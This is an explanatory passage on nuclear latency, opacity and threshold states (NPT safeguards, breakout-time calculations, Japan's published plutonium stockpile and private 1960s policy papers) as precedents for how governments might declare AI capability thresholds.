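# Nuclear latency, opacity and threshold states as precedents for declaring AI capability levels

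## Declaring a capability instead of counting weapons

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments tell each other when a system developed under their jurisdiction becomes dangerous. AI's history is too short to show whether governments would tell the truth, but nuclear weapons provide a longer record. Since 1945 some states have gathered the means to build a bomb and stopped there, some have built bombs without saying so, and some have hinted that they were close while denying that they meant to finish. Since 1970 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has also required most governments to declare part of this information in writing, for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check. In many of these cases, historians and inspectors have since learned how accurate the statements were.

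In AI, a declaration would usually concern a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that should trigger safeguards or a notification. For example, the threshold might be substantial help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. A model that crosses it supplies enough of the missing expertise, including troubleshooting as well as the recipe, that an attempt which would have failed might succeed, whereas a model below it helps someone with a little scientific knowledge hardly more than a search engine would. Frontier developers (the companies or bodies that train the most capable models) have published thresholds of this kind. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments agreed to work towards shared thresholds, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats that commitment as a next step for later summits.

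People who write about AI governance often draw comparisons with nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work, and excluded anything that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. The works cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Researchers disagree about how useful the comparison is, since AI is software, moves quickly and is mostly in private hands. The range of precedents is narrow for so many works. The review includes wartime secrecy, the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, deterrence, the IAEA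 and the superpower treaties, but it doesn't include states that could build a bomb and have not, or states that built one without announcing it.

### What arms control counts

The superpower treaties are the obvious model, and they mostly relied on counting weapons. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads were on each missile. During short-notice inspections, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect the warheads as they descend, as long as inspectors could still count them.

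By convention, each bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count.

Arms negotiators chose what to count partly by what each side could monitor. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a paper for the US Congress, explained that SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement of the 1970s, limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly for this reason. Satellites can photograph a silo but not the warheads inside a missile. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, therefore presumed that each missile carried the largest number of warheads with which it had been seen tested. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven, though the United States said it carried only three. Lowenthal calculated that, if the same rule applied under the deeper cuts President Reagan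 was then proposing, the 550 Minuteman missiles would count as 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650, out of a total allowance of 5,000. The United States could repeat that the true figure was three per missile, but Lowenthal thought either side would find such a statement very hard to accept once forces were small enough for cheating to bring an advantage.

That rule already moved away from counting. It replaced a number nobody could see with a demonstrated capability, because neither government would take the other's word.

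Counts can also be slightly wrong without much harm. Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *The Aftermath* that the US State Department nevertheless saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, and judged only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A few warheads above the limit of 1,550 are grounds for complaint, but they do not change either country's ability to destroy the other. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a treaty cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

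### Why AI proposals turn to a declared status

Inspectors could count some of the inputs to AI, such as advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed recommend governing chips much as nuclear treaties govern uranium and plutonium. A trained model is a file containing its weights, the long list of numbers fixed by training. Anyone who has the file could run a thousand copies, given enough chips, or take one out of the country on a drive, so a rival would learn very little from a count of models.

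A model also has no single, fixed ability that a government could declare. The same model performs better with a well-chosen prompt, software tools, more computing time for each question or a little further training. A test result is therefore closer to the minimum a model can do than to the maximum. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models, often miss important capabilities. This makes it hard to infer a level of risk from a score, and harder still to draw clear red lines.

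With no useful number to exchange, proposals tend towards a declared status, meaning a yes-or-no statement about whether a system has crossed a capability line. Many combine this with something like a count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a staged plan for the United States and China, which starts with monitoring AI developments and sharing information about them. Each government would notify the other before major training runs above agreed thresholds, which is close to a count because a training run has a measurable size. The two governments would also declare capabilities through annual confidential disclosures about their high-consequence systems, covering what each system is for and what it can do, but not its weights or algorithms.

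The capability level that triggers reporting can be set separately from the level considered dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which imagines a single government-led effort to build very powerful AI, argues that the duty to report should begin below the level at which risks become unacceptable. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it is probably too early for agreed limits. It instead recommends confidence-building measures, which the Cold War powers used to reduce risk through openness.

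A declared status cannot be slightly wrong. If a government answers "not crossed" when a company on its territory has crossed the line, it has misreported the one thing the agreement was for. The government may be honestly mistaken, since a test shows only the minimum a system can do, and outsiders will struggle to distinguish a mistake from a lie. Neither problem was acute for two superpowers with thousands of warheads each, but both were for states where the main question was whether they had, or could soon have, a first bomb. Those states are therefore the better precedent for AI declarations.

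### Two routes to a bomb, and the treaty that governs them

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons that keep the reaction going. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the two most important fissile materials for both civil and military purposes.

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Enrichment, now done mostly in centrifuges, raises that share. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched.

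Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel burns. To extract it, a state must reprocess the spent fuel, chemically separating the plutonium from everything else. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) recounts that the United States developed reprocessing for its wartime weapons programme and used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Civilian scientists later adopted the technique because they wrongly feared that the world would run short of cheap uranium for its reactors. On either route, a state can get most of the way to bomb material with plants that have a legitimate civilian purpose.

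The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is an attempt to manage the overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology, and it divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Every member keeps the right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

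Joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state amounts to a standing declaration that the state will not build a bomb. The state must report its nuclear material and facilities, but not how close it is to having a bomb. An AI agreement built on capability thresholds would demand more than the NPT in this respect, because governments would have to declare the capability itself.

### What the inspectors check

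Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks these reports. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what is in the plant, take samples, fix seals and review camera footage. They judge how much missing material is a concern by using the significant quantity, which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is the approximate amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make one explosive device, after allowing for manufacturing losses. The threshold is cautious because an inspector need not show that the bomb would work. Anyone with the material and a balance can check whether it reaches the threshold, but no equivalent instrument exists for checking an AI capability threshold.

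States face different levels of nuclear scrutiny. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 182 of them had comprehensive agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states open selected facilities voluntarily. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and their agreements cover only specific items (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*), so the IAEA has no standing to ask them about the rest.

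Under nuclear safeguards, a declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of the safeguards system in the 1990s, explained the difference in an article for the IAEA (2003). Material accounting worked well for checking correctness, but inspectors had little evidence for judging completeness, and they began work in each country on the tacit assumption that its first report listed everything. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the early 1990s ended that assumption. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors a much broader declaration, short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and the right to take environmental samples beyond the declared locations.

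Completeness is still much harder to verify. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, the IAEA could conclude for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. If inspectors cannot follow up on a declaration, they can draw neither conclusion. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

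The same two tests would apply to AI. A government might accurately describe every model on its list but omit one that a defence laboratory had trained.

### Four positions a state can take

States near or past the point of having a bomb have taken four broad positions, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Able but not building: Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants and a stock of separated plutonium, and no weapon. This is nuclear latency, the possession of the materials, facilities and skills without the bomb, though analysts disagree about how to measure it.
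- Built but unacknowledged: Israel has never confirmed the nuclear arsenal that almost everyone believes it has. The term for this is opacity, or in Hebrew *amimut*.
- Near and hinting: Iran's officials have spoken of having the means to make a bomb while denying that they want one. A state that could complete a weapon within weeks or months of deciding to is a threshold state, and wording that leaves listeners unsure what it is claiming is declaratory ambiguity.
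- Built and announced: India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and its government then declared the country a nuclear-weapon state.

States with greater nuclear capability do not necessarily say more about it. Israel has said less about its capability than Iran, although it has had more. India declared itself a nuclear-weapon state 24 years after its first nuclear explosion. Japan has no nuclear weapons but reports its plutonium to the IAEA.

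Hedging means deliberately keeping or widening the option to build nuclear weapons later. A stock of plutonium is evidence of latency whether or not the government holding it is hedging. Under the IAEA's own rules, its analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain bomb material without judging whether the state intends to take them.

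## What nuclear latency is and how it is measured

A state has nuclear latency if it has the means to build a nuclear bomb but does not have one, whether or not its leaders want one. The Netherlands is latent because it enriches uranium on a large scale, though hardly anybody believes it wants a bomb.

Latency is also narrower than being an advanced industrial country. Political scientists used to measure it with lists of general indicators. Stephen Meyer's 1984 list had ten, including steel production, nitric acid output and the supply of chemists and explosives specialists, and it classed 34 states as latent. A later, similar index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke is little help in judging who could have a bomb soon, because it could not rank Japan above Peru. It gave Peru, Colombia, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001. All four had run research reactors, but none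 could make plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

A weapons programme differs from latency because it starts with a decision. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2025) counts a state as having a dedicated programme when its leaders have decided to build the bomb and do not intend to turn back, and the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support. He calls such programmes unrestrained and all others restrained, even where officials have considered building a weapon. The wartime Manhattan Project and Iraq's effort under Saddam Hussein in the 1980s were both unrestrained. A government can launch an unrestrained programme years before it has any latency.

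### Hedging and its three kinds

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of states to have nuclear weapons before long. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), asked why that never happened. Part of his answer was that many states were hedging, neither building the bomb nor giving up on it.

Hedging is hard to prove because a plant built to keep a weapons option open looks much like one built to make reactor fuel. Levite (2019) urged researchers to find good primary documents and to consider other explanations for the nuclear activity they observe. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, cites one such document, a formerly secret 1978 paper in which Brazil's National Security Council credited nuclear latency with increasing the country's political and economic bargaining power.

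In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats hedging as one of four strategies. The others are sprinting openly for a bomb, building one in secret, and building one under the protection of a great power that chooses to ignore the effort. Narang divides hedging into technical, insurance and hard hedging, mainly by what holds the government back from building a bomb.

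A technical hedger is a state that develops the parts of a possible weapons programme, usually through civilian research, without having decided whether it wants a weapon. Argentina is a fair example. In November 1983 the head of its atomic energy commission announced that the country had enriched uranium at a pilot plant in Pilcaniyeu. An insurance hedger has a powerful ally and keeps the option of building a weapon in case the ally abandons it, as West Germany did under American protection during the Cold War.

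A hard hedger has no such guarantee and would have reason to go further, but its politicians cannot agree on whether to do so. The Arms Control Association's review of Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* describes these states' position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Sweden was in this position in the 1950s, outside NATO and divided at home over whether to build a bomb. A list of the two countries' reactors would not have shown that West Germany's restraint depended on Washington and Sweden's on a domestic dispute.

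### Counting plants

The most common measure of latency is whether a state has a plant that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Making fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so this measure distinguishes states that could build one fairly soon from states that have only engineering expertise.

Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach used this measure for their Nuclear Latency dataset, which covers 1939 to 2012. They began with the 69 countries that had built at least one research reactor, because they reasoned that a country without one was very unlikely to manage enrichment or reprocessing. They then searched public records for plants. They included a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled out a country only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such plants. They ended up with 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries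 went on to build nuclear weapons. A later release, *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 entries, and Fuhrmann counts 33 countries in the data for his 2024 book.

For their main analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach treated any state with at least one operating plant as latent. This rule is easy to apply but very broad. About 40 per cent of the plants were laboratories, some of which could separate only small amounts of plutonium, so Yugoslavia, with its laboratory near Belgrade, counts the same as Japan, with its commercial plants. Fuhrmann's book uses a stricter measure. According to Lodgaard, it separates partial latency (production in laboratory quantities) from full latency (enough material for at least one bomb). Thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency, and another ten built nuclear weapons.

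Counting plants also misses skills that a country has stopped using. Belgium ran a reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974. In the chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann suggests that if Belgium and Argentina had both started racing for a bomb in the early 1980s, Belgium might well have won, although only Argentina had an active programme for making fissile material. Any list of present-day plants may also be incomplete, since 21 of the 31 countries in the original dataset built at least one plant covertly.

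### Counting material

A second measure divides a state's stock of fissile material by the IAEA's significant quantity. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kg, so a state with 80 kg of separated plutonium has ten significant quantities. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains 60 kg of uranium-235, is 2.4 significant quantities.

Measuring a state's stock of weapons-usable material is better than counting plants at distinguishing a state with a laboratory from one with enough material for an arsenal, and inspectors can check it. But it ignores how fast the state could make more. A state with a huge enrichment plant that sells all its output as reactor fuel scores zero for highly enriched uranium, although it could have enough for a bomb within months. A large stock can also overstate latency if much of the material is abroad, as Japan's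 plutonium is.

The result also can't be read as a number of bombs, because the material needed for each one depends on the designer's skill. An experienced designer could build a bomb with less than one significant quantity, while a beginner with ten might still have no working weapon.

### Counting time

Breakout time, the third measure, combines stocks and plants. It is the time a state would need, after deciding to, to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, the answer comes mostly from a standard formula for the effort of enrichment, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU):

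W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of the enriched product, the waste and the starting material in kilograms, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a state wants 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, which contains one significant quantity, and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. With a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year, the formula gives roughly these results:

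| Starting material | Amount needed | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 13 months |
| Reactor fuel (3.5%) | 780 kg | 2,000 SWU | 5 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 130 kg | 510 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 9 days |

Breakout times fall steeply as enrichment rises because most of the work of removing uranium-238 comes early. A state that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has done about nine tenths of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium. It can therefore shorten its breakout time a great deal without reaching that level, as the dispute over Iran's stock illustrates.

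The formula assumes no delays, but operators may have to rearrange their centrifuges to reach 90 per cent, and some machines will break. They may also have a secret second plant, in which case the true time is shorter than the estimate.

Breakout time ends when the state has the material, which for uranium would normally be a gas in a cylinder. The state must still turn the gas into metal, shape it, and build the explosives and electronics that set off the chain reaction. To use the weapon at long range, it must also make the device small and sturdy enough for a missile. Analysts leave these steps out partly because material is usually the bottleneck and partly because the later work can happen in ordinary-looking workshops, where outsiders have little to measure.

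Japan's breakout time leaves much uncertainty about how soon it could build a weapon. Japan already has separated plutonium, so its breakout time in the strict sense is close to zero. But *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports a 1999 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could have a crude device within a year, and other analysts' estimates of two years and of less than six months. Most of that disagreement must be about the steps that breakout time omits.

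Breakout time is not a useful measure for a state that hasn't yet built a plant. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, and seven have succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to get a first demonstration plant running and 15 to get a large one running, though Iran took 21. A rich country in a hurry might be much quicker. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and it had a deliverable bomb in July 1945.

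### How latency could help a state

Fuhrmann describes three ways in which latency might deter a state's enemies, even though the state has no bomb it could use immediately. The state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if others provoke it, or to build a bomb during a war and then use it. If it is close enough to a bomb, its enemies may also hold back because they are unsure whether it already has one.

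Governments have tried all of these. In 1973 Spain, which was not yet in NATO, sought more American protection by giving US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly. In 1977 a Yugoslav general said that his country would arm itself if anyone attacked it. As for doubt, the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device to use against his troops. Iraq had begun a crash programme the previous August to build a weapon by April 1991, but it failed.

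Sceptics such as the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought latency would make conflict more likely, because each state would fear that its rival might arm first. The time needed to assemble a bomb is also a serious weakness. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and a country facing that sort of invasion would need to have one ready within days. An enemy with more time could bomb the country's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities.

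### What the statistics show

In the first test using the Nuclear Latency dataset, Fuhrmann and Tkach estimated how likely one country was to start a militarised dispute with another in each year from 1945 to 2000. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The probability of a dispute was nearly 40 per cent lower when the potential target was latent, with other factors held at their averages. Latent states also seemed 77 per cent more likely to start disputes, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for active weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach described their findings as preliminary and cautioned that the correlation did not necessarily mean latency was the cause.

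Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Using a different research design and looking at violent disputes, they found no significant link between latency and being attacked less. Latent states were, however, more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency was more likely to harm than to help Iran's economy and security.

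The two results could both be true, since latency might discourage minor threats without preventing wars. But the finding varies too much with the choice of outcome and method to be a firm basis for policy.

In a 2024 book, Fuhrmann tries to explain the mixed results by separating restrained from unrestrained programmes. One test covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. It compares the change in similarity after one rival acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in comparable pairs where neither did. The two countries' positions moved 8 to 12 per cent closer for at least the first six years if the new latent state had a restrained programme, but 10 to 32 per cent further apart if it was racing for a bomb.

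The book's other tests had similar results. States that combined these plants with restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. American allies in this group eventually had more US troops on their soil. Unrestrained programmes brought less reliable deterrence, more arms racing and a significant risk of preventive attack. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) gives three conditions for latent deterrence to work: the means to make fissile material, the ability to reassure others, and stakes high enough that a threat to build a bomb is believable. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are best placed to meet them.

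### Does it help to be closer?

Tristan Volpe argues that more latency can make it harder for a state to win concessions, which is a different task from deterring attack. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a state seeking concessions from Washington does best with an intermediate level of latency. If it has too little, its threat to build a bomb isn't credible, but if it has too much, Washington won't believe its promise to stop in return for a concession and so has no reason to grant one. Volpe's 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, develops this argument through the cases of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and places the best bargaining position around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material.

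Fuhrmann disagrees in part. He thinks being technically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, provided the state can convince others it does not intend to build one. In his analysis, small laboratories help, but much less than full-scale plants. He and Volpe differ mostly over how hard it is for a state to reassure others when it is close to a bomb. Volpe thinks this becomes so difficult that few states will manage it, whereas Fuhrmann points to inspections, treaty membership and the absence of work on explosives as signals that can succeed.

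States sometimes face pressure or attack over nuclear latency before they have achieved it. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador warned in a cable that the whole range of security and political relations between the two countries was at stake. South Korea dropped the purchase. A study limited to states with working plants would miss this case and that of Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981 before it was operating.

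This is one of several selection effects that could distort the statistics, because states do not acquire enrichment plants at random. Latency can look protective because some states with plants, like the Netherlands, are rich, have strong allies and were unlikely to be attacked anyway, or dangerous because other states build plants when they feel threatened. Fuhrmann compares each pair of rivals before and after, which removes differences between countries that stay the same over time but not those that change. For example, a government may find it easier to show restraint when relations with a rival are already improving, so some of the 8 to 12 per cent may reflect an improvement that would have happened without the plant.

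Fuhrmann also acknowledges that he coded restraint from what latent states were doing, although his theory depends on what their rivals believed, and officials in the same government often disagree about that. He therefore regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies.

Israel's bombing of Iran in June 2025 is more recent than anything in these datasets. It counts against the idea that advanced plants protect a state by themselves. Fuhrmann had argued in his book that operating enrichment plants can make attack less attractive, because states with such plants usually have dispersed sites and may have hidden ones. But the attack fits his warning, published two months earlier, that American and Israeli officials' suspicions of Iran were increasing the danger of preventive strikes. On balance, it seems reasonable to claim that latency can bring some influence to states that others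 trust, but the evidence that it prevents serious attacks on distrusted states is weak.

### Seeing latency from outside

All three measures put states on a scale, even the plant count once researchers account for the size of the plants. A state can move along that scale for decades with no single day on which it becomes latent. Fuhrmann credits Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, with suggesting in the 1970s that the useful question was how long a country would need to get a bomb if it decided to. There is a separate dispute over where on the scale a state starts to count as having a bomb.

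Outsiders can often place a state on the scale without its help. The NPT allows enrichment and reprocessing under inspection, which is one reason Whitlark and Mehta (2019) thought latency might spread. Large civilian plants are usually public knowledge from the start. In 1958 the CIA judged that only three non-nuclear countries, France, Canada and Sweden, could have a bomb within five years. It based this on their access to fissile material rather than their wider industrial strength. Secret plants take longer to find, but the United States had known about Iran's enrichment plant near Qom for three years before revealing it in 2009.

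A state's motives are much harder to observe than its nuclear facilities. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* argues that, given the threat from China, Japan's latency is preferable both to a Japanese bomb and to no latency at all. That judgement depends on what kind of state Japan is and could not be derived from its breakout time. But a neighbour who can see a large facility and knows roughly what it produces can estimate how close the state is to having bomb material, even if its government says nothing.

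## Japan's open stockpiles and disclaimed intention

Each summer the Japanese government publishes how much separated plutonium the country owns, where it is and what happened to it during the previous year, so neighbouring countries don't have to estimate the stockpile. The government also repeats that all of it is for peaceful use. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts the total at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. The third column below shows the figures divided by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

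| Where the plutonium is | Kilograms | Significant quantities | Fissile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 470 | 65% |
| Japan: fuel fabrication plant | 3,907 | 490 | 69% |
| Japan: reactors and research sites | 2,224 | 280 | 67% |
| **Japan, total** | **9,911** | **1,240** | **67%** |
| United Kingdom | 21,693 | 2,710 | 66% |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 | 64% |
| **All** | **44,392** | **5,550** | **66%** |

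The 1,240 significant quantities held in Japan better indicate what it could do by itself. British and French plants separated the rest from Japanese spent fuel under contract, and Japan would need those governments' help to get it back. It usually returns as MOX, a reactor fuel that mixes uranium and plutonium oxides. In 2025 Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium, but its domestic stock still rose by 1.3 tonnes, about 160 significant quantities, because a shipment of MOX fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station.

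### Whether reactor plutonium makes a bomb

Bomb designers want plutonium that is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239. Power companies leave fuel in their reactors for years, so other isotopes build up, and only about two thirds of Japan's plutonium stock is fissile. The most troublesome isotope is plutonium-240, whose atoms split spontaneously and release stray neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the explosives finish compressing the metal, so the bomb blows apart early and yields much less energy. Reactor-grade plutonium is also hotter and more radioactive, which makes it harder to handle. On this view, 1,240 significant quantities is an accounting figure with little military meaning.

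The counterargument is that reactor-grade plutonium can still make a nuclear bomb, even if a poor one. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium it classed as reactor-grade. The exact composition remains secret and may have been closer to weapon-grade than Japan's stock is. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple design using reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced nuclear power could use it to make weapons that performed about as well as those made from weapon-grade plutonium. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to both grades. It estimates that a state could turn fresh MOX fuel into metal bomb parts within about three weeks.

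The objection about quality matters most for a country that wants a reliable arsenal. In 1981, researchers at Japan's National Defense College reached a similar view of a Japanese weapons program as a whole. According to The Japan Times (2004), they found that Japan could build simple atomic bombs but would need full American support to develop the delivery vehicles for usable weapons.

### How the reporting works

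Plant operators first check their books against what they measure. At the end of 2025, operators measured 3.2 kg less plutonium at the reprocessing plants than the books showed, and 0.5 kg more at the fuel plant. Japan's Cabinet Office publishes these differences and says they can come from measurement errors or powder sticking to equipment. The larger difference is less than half a significant quantity, in a stock of nearly four tonnes.

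Japan has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994. In February of that year, nine countries began negotiating common rules for openness about civil plutonium, and in 1997 they agreed on the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium. Under the guidelines, each country sends the IAEA an annual figure for its separated plutonium, rounded to 100 kg, and an estimate of the plutonium still in its spent fuel. Japan voluntarily adds a breakdown by type of facility and the annual changes. Nothing forces a participant to keep reporting, and the latest international table, for the end of 2024, lists the holdings of China, one of the nine, as "unreported".

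A third layer covers what the plutonium is for. Japan has long promised not to hold plutonium without a specific purpose, but Acton's *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem* (2015) pointed out that the promise had no time limit. Plutonium that a company expected to burn in 30 years did not count as excess, so the stock could grow indefinitely without breaking the pledge. In July 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, announced that Japan would reduce the stock. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) attributes the change to internal debate, media coverage, pressure from allies and neighbours, and the poor economics of plutonium fuel. Power companies must now publish annual plans for using their plutonium, and the commission comments on them. The total has fallen from about 47 tonnes when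 Acton wrote to 44.4 tonnes.

Finally, the IAEA concluded from its inspections in June 2026 that all of Japan's nuclear material, not only what Japan had declared, had remained in peaceful activities during 2025. Inspectors can miss undeclared work, as they did in South Korea, which admitted in 2004 to experiments it had never reported. But few countries give inspectors as much information and access as Japan does.

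The IAEA's conclusion covers what happened to the nuclear material. The agency offers no opinion on whether a Japanese government has ever wanted to be able to build a bomb, so historians have had to use internal papers to study that question.

### What officials wrote in private

Kishi (2018), in *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration*, found 17 studies on nuclear policy from 1963 to 1970 commissioned by Japan's Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency. Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, finished a secret one about six weeks after China's first atomic test on 16 October 1964. He advised against building a bomb because a force that could survive an attack and retaliate against China and the Soviet Union would cost more than Japan could afford, most Japanese people opposed it, and the United States would too. But he wrote that Japan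 should keep the latent ability to build nuclear weapons in case they ever became unavoidable, and that it could demonstrate this ability through civilian nuclear power and satellites launched on Japanese rockets.

This is very close to what Narang calls insurance hedging. But the report was advice, and the research office chose its own topics and authors without consulting the prime minister's staff. The office printed 200 copies and sent some to the staff. Kishi thinks the report probably influenced Prime Minister Eisaku Sato, who met President Lyndon Johnson the following month. Sato assured Johnson that Japan would not build nuclear weapons, and Johnson promised to defend Japan with American ones if necessary. Sato said Japanese opinion made it impossible to report this publicly.

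In March 1967 two more of the office's advisers went to see Sato. They warned in their report that a Japanese bomb might look like distrust of American protection and so weaken the alliance. That December Sato told parliament that he would keep Japan safe under what became the *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan records as "not possessing, not producing and not permitting the introduction of nuclear weapons". Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that parliament adopted them in 1971 as national policy, which guides governments without binding them in law. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which is legally binding, limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. All three principles concern weapons, so a government could keep them while maintaining the ability to make a bomb.

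Officials said as much to each other, and to selected foreigners, during 1969:

- In February, foreign ministry officials met West German counterparts at the resort of Hakone. West German papers record that the Japanese hinted at possessing nuclear arms and sought support. The ministry effectively acknowledged the talks in a report four decades later, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010).
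- Senior diplomats drafted a secret paper of about 100 pages called "Prerequisites of Japan's Foreign Policy". It recommended that Japan produce no nuclear weapons but keep the financial and technical potential to do so, whatever pressure foreigners applied. The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun revealed it in 1994, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed* carried the story abroad.
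- In September, Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi told the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, that Japan was capable of arming itself but that its people were firmly resolved not to. The Japan Times (2007) reports that Aichi was trying to fend off Soviet pressure to join the NPT.
- In November, Sato and President Richard Nixon signed a secret minute that would let the United States bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in a great emergency. Wakaizumi had negotiated it. This cut directly against the third principle, less than two years after Sato had announced it.

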